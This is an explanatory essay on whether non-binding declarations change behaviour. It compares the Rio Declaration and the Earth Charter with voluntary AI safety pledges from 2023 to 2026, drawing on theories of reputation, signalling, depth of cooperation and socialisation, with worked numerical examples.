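# Do non-binding declarations change behaviour? The Earth Charter, the Rio Declaration and voluntary AI safety commitments

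## The declarations, the AI pledges and how to tell whether behaviour changed

A non-binding declaration is a written statement of principles or promises that no court can enforce against the parties behind it. Governments issue such declarations at summits, and civil-society groups circulate them for endorsement. Since July 2023, developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have made several such pledges about safety. Researchers in law, political science and economics have long asked whether such texts change what their signatories do. Most of the evidence comes from environmental policy, human rights and corporate responsibility, where researchers have had decades to observe what signatories did after making a promise. The Rio Declaration and the Earth Charter provide a longer record for comparison with the AI pledges.

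### The Rio Declaration and the Earth Charter

The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is a list of 27 principles that governments adopted on 14 June 1992, after months of negotiation, at the conference in Rio de Janeiro known as the "Earth Summit". Most of the principles concern the conduct of states. Governments are to enact effective environmental legislation, take a precautionary approach "according to their capabilities", and assess the environmental impact of projects likely to do significant harm. The governments at the conference adopted the Declaration together rather than signing it as they would a treaty, and companies and citizens have no way to join. The text contains no reporting duty, reviewing body or penalty. Principle 27, under which states and people "shall cooperate in good faith" to fulfil the rest, comes closest to a general commitment.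 The principles also vary in how far anyone could check compliance. An observer can look up whether a country has a law on environmental impact assessment, but no state could break Principle 25, which says that peace, development and environmental protection are "interdependent and indivisible", because it describes no conduct.

Maurice Strong, secretary general of the Rio summit, had proposed that governments adopt an Earth Charter there, but according to *A Short History of the Earth Charter Initiative* they could not agree on its principles. In 1994 Strong and Mikhail Gorbachev, the former Soviet leader, restarted the project outside government. An independent commission approved the text in March 2000 and launched it in The Hague that June. It has 16 main principles and 61 supporting ones, on subjects including ecosystem protection, poverty, gender equality and disarmament. *The Earth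 Charter* (Earth Charter Commission, 2000) offers them as a standard for "all individuals, organizations, businesses, governments, and transnational institutions", any of which can endorse it. Thousands of organisations have done so, including UNESCO and the US Conference of Mayors. They make a broad commitment "to adopt and promote the values and objectives of the Charter", with no target, deadline or review procedure. By 2008 the Initiative had begun to emphasise using the Charter in practice, for instance as a framework for organisations to assess themselves. The drafters do not seem to have thought endorsement sufficient, since they ended the Charter by calling on nations to support its principles with a legally binding instrument.

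### Soft law and hard law

Both documents are soft law, written norms or promises that are not legally binding but create expectations about conduct. Hard law, such as treaties, statutes and regulations, is legally binding. This definition of soft law simplifies the one that the law professors Guzman and Meyer (2010) proposed for states in *International Soft Law*, and extends it to companies. The main element of the definition is expectation. A government that publicly promises to warn its neighbours of chemical spills gives them reason to expect a warning, even though they cannot sue if none comes.

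Scholars disagree on whether soft law is law. The French jurist Prosper Weil, whom Guzman and Meyer quote, held that such obligations are "simply not law at all". Kenneth Abbott, Duncan Snidal and Michael Reisman have used "soft" differently, to describe obligations so imprecise that a wide range of conduct would satisfy them. That definition includes vague treaties and may exclude precise voluntary pledges. Guzman and Meyer still define soft law by how binding it is, but treat it as a continuum of weakening commitments, from fully binding treaties to purely political positions. They admit that it is hard to tell where soft law ends and mere politics begins, for example when a leader makes a promise in a speech.

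Their example of a hard case is SALT II, an arms-control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. President Carter signed it in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would not seek ratification either. Reagan nevertheless said that the United States would abide by the treaty's terms as long as the Soviet Union did. For several years both governments followed them, though neither had a settled legal duty to do so. That matters more for the question of behaviour than the arrangement's legal label, which lawyers can dispute. But the two rivals' restraint does not settle whether the text caused it, since either government might have had its own reasons not to exceed the limits.

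Vague wording is a bigger obstacle to measuring conduct than the "non-binding" label. If nearly anything a signatory does would fit the wording, we learn little from finding that it kept its promise.

### The AI pledges

Leading American AI developers made their first joint pledge on 21 July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The commitments included internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it could cause harm. The official text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), limits the promises about particular models to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration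 Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023); The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* names them. Apple joined in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

Two gaps in the 2023 text affect whether anyone could tell if a company had kept its word. The reporters O'Brien and Miller pointed out that some of the commitments involve third-party oversight but don't say who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The policy researchers Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text does not explicitly connect red-teaming results to the decision to release a model. Under that wording, a company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have done the testing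 it promised.

Safety frameworks address that second gap. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do if its models reach them. Typically the company sets a threshold for a capability, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and tests its models against it as they grow more capable. If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies the safeguards described in the framework, and some frameworks commit the company to withholding the model until those safeguards are ready. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Also in May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised, in the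 extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. A framework is more specific than the 2023 commitments, but the company that writes it usually also runs the tests and can revise the text, so anyone judging compliance has to decide which version to use.

The White House agreement of 29 September 2026 goes by two names. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), six companies agreed to put internal controls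 in place, have an outside auditor assess them and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is a fair description of soft law, and Duball reported that it came with no enforcement mechanism. In December the companies agreed dates for several of the steps, though *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) stresses that the pledges remain voluntary.

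It is unclear who signed the Dumfries House Principles, which were published on 4 December 2026 after a meeting King Charles convened in Scotland. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse), citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The organiser's own announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026), lists participants from those companies and Amazon only as contributors to the text. The ten principles are closer to the Earth Charter than to a safety framework. According to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), they include that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design and that people should share its benefits and burdens fairly.

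| Date | Pledge | Signatories | Subject | Check on compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. Added September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI. Added July 2024: Apple | Red-teaming, security of model weights (a model's trained parameters), sharing of safety information, marking of AI-made audio and images | Some outside testing; no named auditor |
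| From September 2023 | Company safety frameworks | Each company for itself, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Dangerous capabilities, thresholds and safeguards | Mainly the company's own tests; outside review varies |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu; a few others later | Publishing a safety framework and acting on it | Public reporting by the companies; no monitoring body |
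| September 2026 | White House Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended | An outside auditor and a board committee at each company; no enforcement mechanism |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Disputed; contributors came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and elsewhere | Ten general principles for human-centred AI | None announced |

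### Endorsement, compliance and effect

Asking whether a pledge worked can mean asking how many signed it, how many keep it, or what signing caused. An endorsement is a public statement of support for a text and is easy to count. Compliance is conduct that matches the text, whatever the reason for it. The effect of signing is the difference between what a signatory did and what it would have done without signing. Nobody can observe this difference directly, because each company or country either signs or doesn't.

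A declaration can have high compliance and no effect. The United States has required environmental impact assessments for major federal projects since 1970, so it already complied with that part of the Rio Declaration when governments adopted it. A promise can also change behaviour without being kept. If a company promises to cut its emissions by half but cuts them by 30%, and would have cut them by only 10% without the promise, then the promise increased the cut by 20 percentage points.

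Timing can also mislead about cause. Five days after the White House announcement of July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Ee and O'Brien thought this lent weight to the commitments, which included sharing such practices. But the companies had probably planned the forum before the announcement, since four large companies are unlikely to have set up a joint body in five days. If so, the signing cannot have been the whole cause, although the talks that led up to it may have helped. The other three signatories, Amazon, Meta and Inflection, were not among the founders.

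An invented example makes the difference between compliance and effect easier to see. Twenty companies are each working to improve some measure of safety. Ten sign a pledge to improve it by 15% over two years, and ten do not sign. The signatories go on to improve by 20% each and the non-signatories by 18%. Every signatory has complied, and a press release could truthfully describe the pledge as a complete success. The non-signatories also beat the target, however, so at first sight signing accounts for at most 2 points of the 20. The record from before the pledge then casts doubt on those 2 points as well:

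| | Improvement in the two years before | Improvement in the two years after | Change in pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten signatories | 12% | 20% | +8 points |
| Ten non-signatories | 10% | 18% | +8 points |
| Gap | 2 points | 2 points | 0 |

The signatories were improving 2 points faster than the non-signatories before they signed, and they still were afterwards, so the best estimate of the effect of signing is zero. Both groups sped up by the same amount, perhaps because customers had started to care or because a new tool had made the work cheaper.

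What produced the gap in this example is selection, the tendency of those who already behave well, or plan to, to be the ones who sign. In general:

observed gap = effect of signing + gap that would have existed anyway

Here the observed gap is 2 points. If the signatories would have improved by 20% without the pledge, the gap would have been 2 points anyway, so the pledge had no effect. The gap that would have existed without the pledge can also be negative. When companies with poor records sign to deflect criticism, a plain comparison makes a pledge look less effective than it was.

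The before-and-after comparison in the table is called difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the pledge, the gap between signatories and non-signatories would have stayed the same. This assumption can fail in ways that hide a real effect. Companies that know a pledge is coming may improve early, which makes their trend before the pledge look better than it would otherwise have been. Non-signatories may copy the signatories, so that the pledge improves both groups and the gap between them doesn't widen. Zero effect is therefore the most likely reading of the invented figures but not the only one, so the example shows only that the effect may be zero.

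It is hard to find a good comparison group for the AI pledges. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting of September 2026 but did not sign the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). However, both signed pledges in 2023 and in Seoul, and both sent people to work on the Dumfries House text. If they behave much like the six signatories from now on, the accord may have had no effect, or the earlier pledges may already have changed how all eight companies behave.

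Having few companies to compare also makes an effect harder to detect. Suppose that improvement varies from company to company with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 10 points. With ten companies in each group, the gap between the groups' average improvements would have to reach about 9 points to pass the usual statistical test, which requires that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. With six signatories and two non-signatories, the gap would have to reach about 20 points.

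## Why an unenforceable promise might alter conduct: reputation, signalling and socialisation

If no court will punish a broken promise, something else has to make a signatory keep it. Researchers who treat signatories as self-interested look at how others react to a breach. Other researchers think joining a group can change what a signatory wants, or at least what it feels it must be seen doing. The promise may also change nothing, and only reveal what the signatory was going to do anyway.

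### When breaking a promise pays

Andrew Guzman developed the self-interest account for states in *How International Law Works* (2008). In a summary for the international-law blog Opinio Juris, *Opening Comments on How International Law Works* (2008), he assumes that states are rational and selfish and explains their compliance by reputation, reciprocity and retaliation. A party's reputation is what others believe about whether it keeps its promises, and a party that damages it will get less in return for its next promise. Reciprocity means that when one side stops performing, the other stops too. Guzman and Meyer give the example of the Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909, which has lasted because the United States and Canada each know that if they breach it, the other will stop complying. Retaliation is a punishment that also harms the party imposing it, such as a trade sanction.

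All of these make a breach costly only if somebody notices it. A self-interested party therefore keeps its promise when:

gain from breach < chance that others notice × loss if they notice

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would save $10 million by breaking a promise but lose $20 million in future business if others noticed. If the chance of their noticing is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 × $20 million = $6 million, so the company breaks the promise. If an outside auditor raises that chance to 0.8, the expected loss rises to $16 million and the company keeps the promise, even though its wording is the same and nobody cares about it more than before. Breaking the promise is profitable only when the chance of being noticed is below 0.5.

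An auditor can't help if the company would lose less from being noticed than it would gain from breaking the promise. If it would lose only 9 and gain more than that, it would break the promise even if others were certain to notice. The gain matters just as much as the loss, and competition between AI companies could raise it. Observers also have to recognise what the company did as a breach. Guzman and Meyer point out that third parties often cannot observe the conduct, and that without a neutral judge the wronged party cannot show who was at fault. A vague promise makes it even harder to tell whether there was a breach.

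Reciprocity and retaliation also have limits. Reciprocity does not suit human rights agreements, since no government would respond to another's breach by mistreating its own citizens. Retaliation faces what Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, calls the sanctioners' dilemma: everyone who benefits from a rule wants violators punished, but each would rather leave the expense to someone else. Guzman sees reputation as the way around this dilemma. Observers lose nothing by thinking less of a promise-breaker, so they have no reason to leave it to others.

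Thompson thinks Guzman dismisses retaliation too early. In Thompson's model, a powerful state punishes a breach if the breach harms it more than punishing would, including the political harm if other states see the punishment as aggression. For example, a breach might do the state 10 units of harm, while punishing it would do 7 and other states' disapproval would add 5. The state ignores the breach if it expects disapproval, since 12 is more than 10, but punishes if it expects support. Other states find it riskier to support punishment when the rules are unclear, so a precise declaration might make punishment more likely even though it provides for none.

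### What observers learn from a kept promise

The condition leaves open how large the loss would be. Guzman (2006) argued in *Reputation and International Law*, an essay answering two sceptics of international law, that a party's reputation changes only when its conduct surprises people. Iceland would gain no trust by promising not to invade Lesotho and keeping that promise. A government that fails to carry out an environmental treaty because of a civil war need not lose any, as everyone expected the failure.

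In his model, observers expect a party to keep a promise up to some limit of cost, and the limit is higher for a party with a good reputation than for one with a bad reputation. Suppose the limits are 12 and 5. If keeping the promise costs 3, observers expect both parties to keep it and learn nothing when they do. If it costs 20, they expect both to break it, and a breach does little harm to either reputation. If it costs 8, they expect only the party with the good reputation to keep it, so that party loses trust by breaking the promise and the other gains trust by keeping it.

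So broad statements of principle do little for their endorsers' reputations, because such statements rarely require any sacrifice. The model also suggests that breaking a pledge harms a signatory's reputation less as breaches become common, because observers come to expect them.

A state that expects to negotiate many more agreements has more reason to protect its reputation than one that expects few. Thompson, discussing Guzman's book, lists cases in which reputation fails to secure compliance: a "pariah" state has little reputation left to lose, and a government may care more about looking tough or standing by an ally than about keeping its word.

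### Brewster's objections and the replies

In *The limits of reputation on compliance*, the law professor Rachel Brewster (2009) accepted that reputation has some effect but thought Guzman had overstated it. She argued that the reputation belongs to the state, while the government making the decision may soon leave office. If the loss of 20 in the example above fell evenly over ten years and the person deciding were to leave after four, that person would count a loss of only 8. Even certain discovery would not then outweigh a gain of 10, so the auditor would no longer secure compliance. Brewster's point seems to apply to chief executives as well, though shareholders who expect future losses may mark down a company's value while its chief executive is still there. Phelan (2009), in *State Reputation as a Public Good*, made the related argument that states will not generally meet costly obligations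 for the sake of reputation unless somebody can capture the benefit privately or domestic politics solves the public-good problem.

Brewster argued that the reputational penalty is also weaker because observers know that governments change. Many commentators thought the Bush administration's treatment of detainees at Guantanamo Bay had damaged the reputation of the United States. If observers blamed that administration's views, a new president could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed what American voters would tolerate, repair would take longer, and if they blamed the power the constitution gives presidents in wartime, it might be impossible in the short term. In that last case, presidents would have little reason to protect the country's reputation, because it would be hard to change whatever they did.

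A state's breach on one subject may also be a poor guide to its conduct on another. In Brewster's example, a Green Party wins an election, and other states might expect its government to keep environmental treaties better than its predecessor did and trade treaties worse. This limit on reputation matters most for agreements that need wide participation, such as those on climate change. Shutting a country out of future climate agreements because it missed its emissions target would harm the climate further, so the threat is not credible unless the country also stands to lose something on another subject.

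Guzman had partly answered the point about separate subjects in 2006. He argued that if states have one reputation for trade and another for the environment, their conduct in trade affects their trade reputation more than it would a general one. A state that needs trade agreements then has a stronger reason to keep them. This is a good reply for trade, but it also implies that a state that doesn't value its environmental reputation has less reason to protect it, which was the other half of the objection.

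Brewster's most serious complaint is that the theory can explain any outcome. The United States violated world trade rules when it raised steel tariffs in 2002, and Guzman's account was consistent with this doing great harm to the country's reputation or almost none. If a state complies, one can say that reputation mattered enough, and if it doesn't, that other interests outweighed reputation. Brewster repeated the charge in a longer article, *Unpacking the State's Reputation* (2009). Engle (2010) replied to that article in *U.N. Packing the State's Reputation?*, but mainly disputed its premise that international law has no central enforcement, citing peacekeepers and international courts, and did not resolve the argument about reputation.

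The condition is easier to test by comparing cases than by explaining single ones. Nobody can measure the loss in advance, but a researcher can see whether compliance rises when breaches become easier to detect. Guzman's 2008 paper, also titled *Reputation and International Law*, links better information to more effective reputational sanctions. If similar signatories behaved the same with and without an outside check, that would count against his argument. Guzman claims only a modest effect, writing that reputation puts "a thumb on the scale". Thompson considered this closer to the sceptics' view than to the optimism of the book.

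All of this assumes that reputation roughly follows conduct. Sharman (2007), in *Rationalist and Constructivist Perspectives on Reputation*, argued that reputation rests on associations, feelings and social cues rather than an objective record, using the example of how small states come to be classed as tax havens. If that is right, a well-liked company could break a promise with little damage to its reputation, and a disliked one could get little credit for keeping it.

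### Why parties choose a promise they can break

If binding promises are more credible, it is odd that parties who want to cooperate so often make non-binding ones. Guzman and Meyer remark that it would be surprising to see General Motors make an unenforceable written agreement with its major suppliers. They offer four explanations for why states often make such agreements with each other.

Sometimes the parties only need to coordinate on the same rule, and once they have, none of them gains by departing from it. Twenty-seven countries use a non-binding memorandum, agreed in Paris, to harmonise their inspections of ships for compliance with pollution and safety conventions. Compliance with such texts should be high, but it doesn't show whether parties would keep a non-binding promise when they could gain by breaking it. A shared format for reporting AI incidents might work this way, at least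 for companies that already want to report them.

*Loss avoidance.* When a buyer breaks a contract and pays damages, the seller gains what the buyer loses, but when a state loses its reputation, nobody gains, so the parties as a group are worse off. Breaching a treaty damages a state's reputation more than breaching soft law, so a treaty deters some breaches but increases the loss from those that still happen. Suppose that preventing a breach is worth 15 to the parties together, and that each breach that still happens under a treaty causes an extra loss of reputation worth 10. If a treaty would prevent one breach but not three others, the parties would gain 15 and lose 30, so they do better with soft law. If it would prevent three breaches and fail to prevent one, they would gain 45 and lose 10, so they should sign the treaty.

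*Delegation.* Parties who expect their rules to become outdated may want to let one party take the lead in changing them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 45 member states issue non-binding export guidelines, had long prohibited civilian nuclear trade with India. The United States negotiated its own deal with India in 2005 and 2006 without first going to the group, and in September 2008 the other members accepted it despite substantial criticism. Guzman and Meyer distinguish this from ordinary cheating. A cheat hopes that the others won't notice and will keep complying, whereas a state that wants to change the rule acts in public and hopes the others will follow. A company that openly rewrites its safety framework resembles a state trying to change the rule, though the rewrite may still mainly free the company from an inconvenient promise.

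An international court's ruling generally binds only the parties to the case, but other states read it to find out what the underlying law requires. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that a third state may use force in collective self-defence only if its ally has suffered an armed attack. That reading has since become part of how lawyers understand the law of self-defence. Guzman and Meyer call such rulings, along with standards issued by international organisations, "international common law". International common law works differently from a voluntary pledge because it interprets rules that are already binding.

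Guzman and Meyer think that soft law creates weaker pressure to comply than hard law when all else is equal. They add that all else often isn't equal, because states may accept more demanding terms if the text does not bind them. A non-binding text could then change conduct more than a less demanding treaty. This depends on the parties using their freedom to promise more, which they do not seem to have done in many broad declarations.

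### Costly and free signals

A promise might also matter because of what others can infer from someone making it. Signalling means revealing a hidden quality through an act that parties without that quality would find too costly. Suppose a pledge to carry out extensive safety testing would cost a careful firm 2, because it already does most of the work, and a careless firm 8. Customers and regulators cannot tell the firms apart, but will give any signatory benefits worth 5. The careful firm gains 3 by signing, while the careless firm would lose 3 and so does not sign. Others can then infer that a firm that signs is careful.

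A signature distinguishes two firms only if the reward for signing is more than it costs one firm to sign and less than it costs the other. If signing costs nothing, both firms sign, and observers learn nothing from seeing either name on the list and will eventually stop rewarding signatories.

The careless firm also has another option, which is to sign and then not do the testing. What that costs depends on the reputation condition. If others have a 0.3 chance of noticing and the firm would lose 10, the expected cost is 3, which is less than the reward of 5. An auditor who raises the chance to 0.8 makes cheating as expensive as testing:

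| Pledge | Careful firm's net gain | Careless firm's net gain | Who signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories must do the testing | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 8 = −3 | Careful firm only |
| Free to sign, nothing required | 5 | 5 | Both, until the reward disappears |
| Testing promised, 0.3 chance of notice | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 3 = 2, by cheating | Both, until the reward disappears |
| Testing promised, 0.8 chance of notice | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 8 = −3, whether it tests or cheats | Careful firm only |

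An auditor therefore affects who signs as well as who complies. Yet even a signal that works perfectly may only sort careful firms from careless ones, as in the first row, without making either firm safer. The pledge would change conduct if the reward persuaded a firm to become careful. For example, a careless firm that could become careful at a one-off cost of 2 would then gain 3 by signing.

Guzman applied the same reasoning to treaties in another blog post, *Reputation, Human Rights, and Humanitarian Law, A Response to Roger Alford* (Opinio Juris, 2008). Everyone already expected Switzerland to meet its obligations to the International Criminal Court, so it gained no reputation for compliance by joining. He guessed that Switzerland joined because membership placed almost no burden on it and showed some vague support for the court.

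Refusing to join can be more informative than joining. Once a text is open for signature, a state that doesn't sign looks reluctant to do what the text asks. Guzman thought the United States had suffered for staying out of the International Criminal Court and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. A pledge that places no burden on signatories may therefore attract nearly everybody, including parties that expect to gain nothing from signing but don't want to be seen refusing. So a long list of signatories is weak evidence that the pledge matters to any of them.

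It is harder to explain why governments that violate human rights sign human rights treaties. Guzman admitted that scholars were still looking for a satisfying answer. *Rational Choice, Reputation, and Human Rights Treaties*, a review of his book, concludes that explaining this requires a broader idea of reputation than his, which covers only whether a state keeps its legal promises.

### High compliance with shallow promises

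By the 1990s several scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, had found that states generally comply with international agreements and that enforcement has little to do with it. They attributed most failures to ambiguous texts, lack of capacity and events outside a government's control, and recommended help and transparency rather than punishment. If they are right, being unenforceable does little to make a voluntary pledge less effective.

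Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that states usually comply with their agreements but disputed that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few mistakes in either, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose their agreements, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break.

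Downs and colleagues call the missing variable "depth of cooperation", meaning how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating it from conditions at signing or from the trend beforehand. If a government promises to cut pollution by 10% when its emissions are already on course to fall by 9%, the promise has a depth of 1 percentage point.

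Downs and colleagues used a model of two countries with tariffs of 100% to show that deeper promises need stronger enforcement. Each country gains if both cut their tariffs, but gains more if only the other does. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. To sustain a cut of 5%, each country has to threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods after a breach. The deepest cut that any threat can sustain is about 37%, which requires a threat to end cooperation permanently. These numbers depend on the payoffs chosen for the model, so the useful result is the general pattern.

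The compliance rate for a voluntary pledge is nearly useless unless we also know how much the pledge required signatories to change. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework required little change from Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had one, and more from companies that did not. The promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous could require a much bigger change, but it stays untested until a company has such a model and wants to release it.

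The argument doesn't prove that unenforced promises are always shallow. Chayes and Chayes argued that a party that expects to be caught may expect to gain less from cheating, because others will adjust their behaviour in response. That could be enough for parties to keep some demanding promises without any sanction. We can test this by checking whether signatories kept promises that required a real change.

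### Socialisation

The explanations so far assume that a signatory has fixed aims and only works out what serves them. Socialisation is the process by which a party takes on a group's norms, through persuasion or pressure to conform. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. An example would be "responsible governments don't use land mines".

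Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle that begins when campaigners, or "norm entrepreneurs", try to persuade others that something has to change. Governments that adopt the norm early usually do so for domestic reasons. Women's suffrage, for instance, began as a demand within a handful of countries. Once a critical mass of governments has adopted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and spreads quickly in a "cascade", as governments respond to pressure from abroad even without much demand at home. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm so much for granted that complying with it provokes no reaction.

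On this account, an early signatory may have acted from conviction or because its voters wanted it to, while a late one may have signed because others had. Campaigners also keep working after the signing. Finnemore and Sikkink describe domestic groups with a minority position who use an international norm to strengthen their position at home. Employees who want their company to delay a product could use its public pledge in the same way. This would give a vague text some influence even if no outsider noticed a breach.

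Arguments about norms easily become circular, taking conduct as proof of a norm and then using the norm to explain the conduct. *Finnemore and Sikkink*, a set of reading notes on adambrown.info, accuses the two scholars of this when they write that slavery would have been impossible unless people believed it appropriate. Their own method reasonably guards against the problem by looking for norms in how people justify their conduct, separately from the conduct itself. The United States went on using land mines in Korea but felt it had to explain why, and Finnemore and Sikkink take the explanation as evidence that a norm against mines was emerging. The example also shows that a norm can exist without changing the conduct it condemns.

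In *How to Influence States* (2004), the law professors Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks separated two processes that "socialisation" can cover. In persuasion, a party comes to believe that the norm is right. In acculturation, it conforms because the group around it does, and because it wants approval or to avoid the discomfort of standing out. It need not agree with the norm or have thought much about it. A persuaded company would run a safety test even if it could skip it unnoticed, whereas an acculturated one might run only the tests that its peers can see.

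Acculturation can also lead a state or company to adopt a policy without putting it into practice. In *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997), the sociologist John Meyer and colleagues argued that states copy models of government from a shared world culture. They expected that even a society newly discovered on an island would soon acquire a government with the usual ministries, whatever its circumstances, because the world expects this of a country. They argued that states often cannot carry out the models they copy, so official policy differs from practice, which they called "decoupling". A country can set up an environment ministry long before it has enough trained inspectors, and a company can publish a safety policy modelled on a competitor's without giving anyone the authority to stop a release.

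In the first years after a signing, it may be impossible to tell decoupling from deliberate window-dressing. Later, a signatory that lacked money or skill should improve its practice as it acquires them. More resources will not change the behaviour of a signatory that never meant to comply, but an outside check might.

### What each mechanism predicts

Several of these mechanisms can operate on the same signatory at once, and a high rate of signing or compliance fits most of them. They differ more in when they expect compliance to fail:

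| Mechanism | Who signs | Who complies | When compliance fails | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reputation, reciprocity and retaliation | Parties that will need others' trust or cooperation later | Those whose expected loss from breach exceeds the gain | Breach is hard to notice or very profitable, or the loss falls on successors | Better detection makes no difference to compliance |
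| Costly signal | Parties that can keep the promise cheaply | Nearly all signatories, most of whom behaved well already | Signing becomes cheap, or cheating becomes easy to hide, so careless parties join | Careless parties sign a costly, well-monitored pledge as often as careful ones |
| Free signal or shallow promise | Nearly everyone | Those whose existing plans already match the text | Keeping the promise starts to require a real sacrifice | Signatories make costly changes that similar non-signatories do not |
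| Persuasion | Parties already convinced or open to argument | Those who come to believe in the norm, even when unobserved | Leaders change their minds, or successors never shared the belief | Compliance stops when nobody is watching |
| Acculturation | Parties whose peers have signed | Signatories that value the group's approval, mainly in what peers can see | Peers stop complying or stop caring | Adoption does not follow what peers do |
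| Adoption without practice | Parties copying a respected model, including some that cannot carry it out | Few at first; more if they gain the capacity | From the start, behind a formal policy | Practice changes as soon as the formal policy does |

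## Legal records: what became of the Rio Declaration's principles

Lawyers have traced the Rio Declaration's principles through treaties, statutes and judgments for more than thirty years. Their work is a good record of how non-binding norms become binding law, a process called hardening. It is weaker evidence about whether the Declaration changed behaviour, because some principles were already entering law before 1992, and a government can pass a law without changing what anyone does.

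### From Earth Charter to Rio Declaration

In 1987 the World Commission on Environment and Development, an independent body chaired by the Norwegian prime minister Gro Harlem Brundtland, recommended a new charter of legal principles to guide states, according to an official United Nations history (2012). The Rio conference was supposed to adopt one. Foo (1992), a member of the working group that negotiated the declaration, recalls in *The Rio Declaration and Its Influence on International Environmental Law* that it was meant to be an inspirational document of no more than a page. By August 1991 the chairman's compilation of proposals had 136 numbered paragraphs.

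The delegates disagreed even about the title. A United Nations list of the drafts shows that Canada called its version "Earth Charter" and the European Community offered "Elements for the Earth Charter", while Australia used both names. Developing countries wanted "Rio de Janeiro Declaration on Environment and Development". According to Foo, one delegate from a developed country said that the Earth Charter should hang in every child's room. A delegate from a developing country replied that not every child has a room, or even a bed.

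Developing countries feared that richer ones would use environmental protection as a pretext to hold back their growth, or as a new condition on aid. They had in mind the United States' recent restrictions on imports of Mexican tuna, imposed because the fishing methods killed dolphins. A trade panel had ruled against the restrictions, and Francioni (2016), in *From Rio to Paris*, recalls that developing countries welcomed the ruling as a check on "green imperialism". Principle 12 of the Declaration, which discourages such unilateral trade measures, reflects the dispute.

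The last preparatory meeting, in March 1992, was nearly over before anyone had a single working text. Seven industrialised and seven developing countries then wrote one in private with the meeting's chairman, Tommy Koh, and the full conference adopted it unaltered. Wirth (1995) points out in *The Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* that fewer than a tenth of the states at Rio took part in these talks. He thinks the consensus was so fragile that nobody dared to reopen the text.

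*Stockholm Declaration (1972) and Rio Declaration (1992)* (Shelton, 2008) describes a bargain in which industrialised and developing countries each got principles they had asked for. Industrialised countries wanted public information and participation, precaution, and the rule that polluters should pay for pollution, which became Principles 10, 15 and 16. Developing countries wanted a right to development (Principle 3), the relief of poverty (Principle 5) and "common but differentiated responsibilities" (Principle 7), meaning that all states should protect the environment, but those that have done more damage and have more money should do more. Shelton also presents the change of title as a compromise, since industrialised countries wanted legal norms and developing countries wanted only political commitments. The text would have been non-binding under either title.

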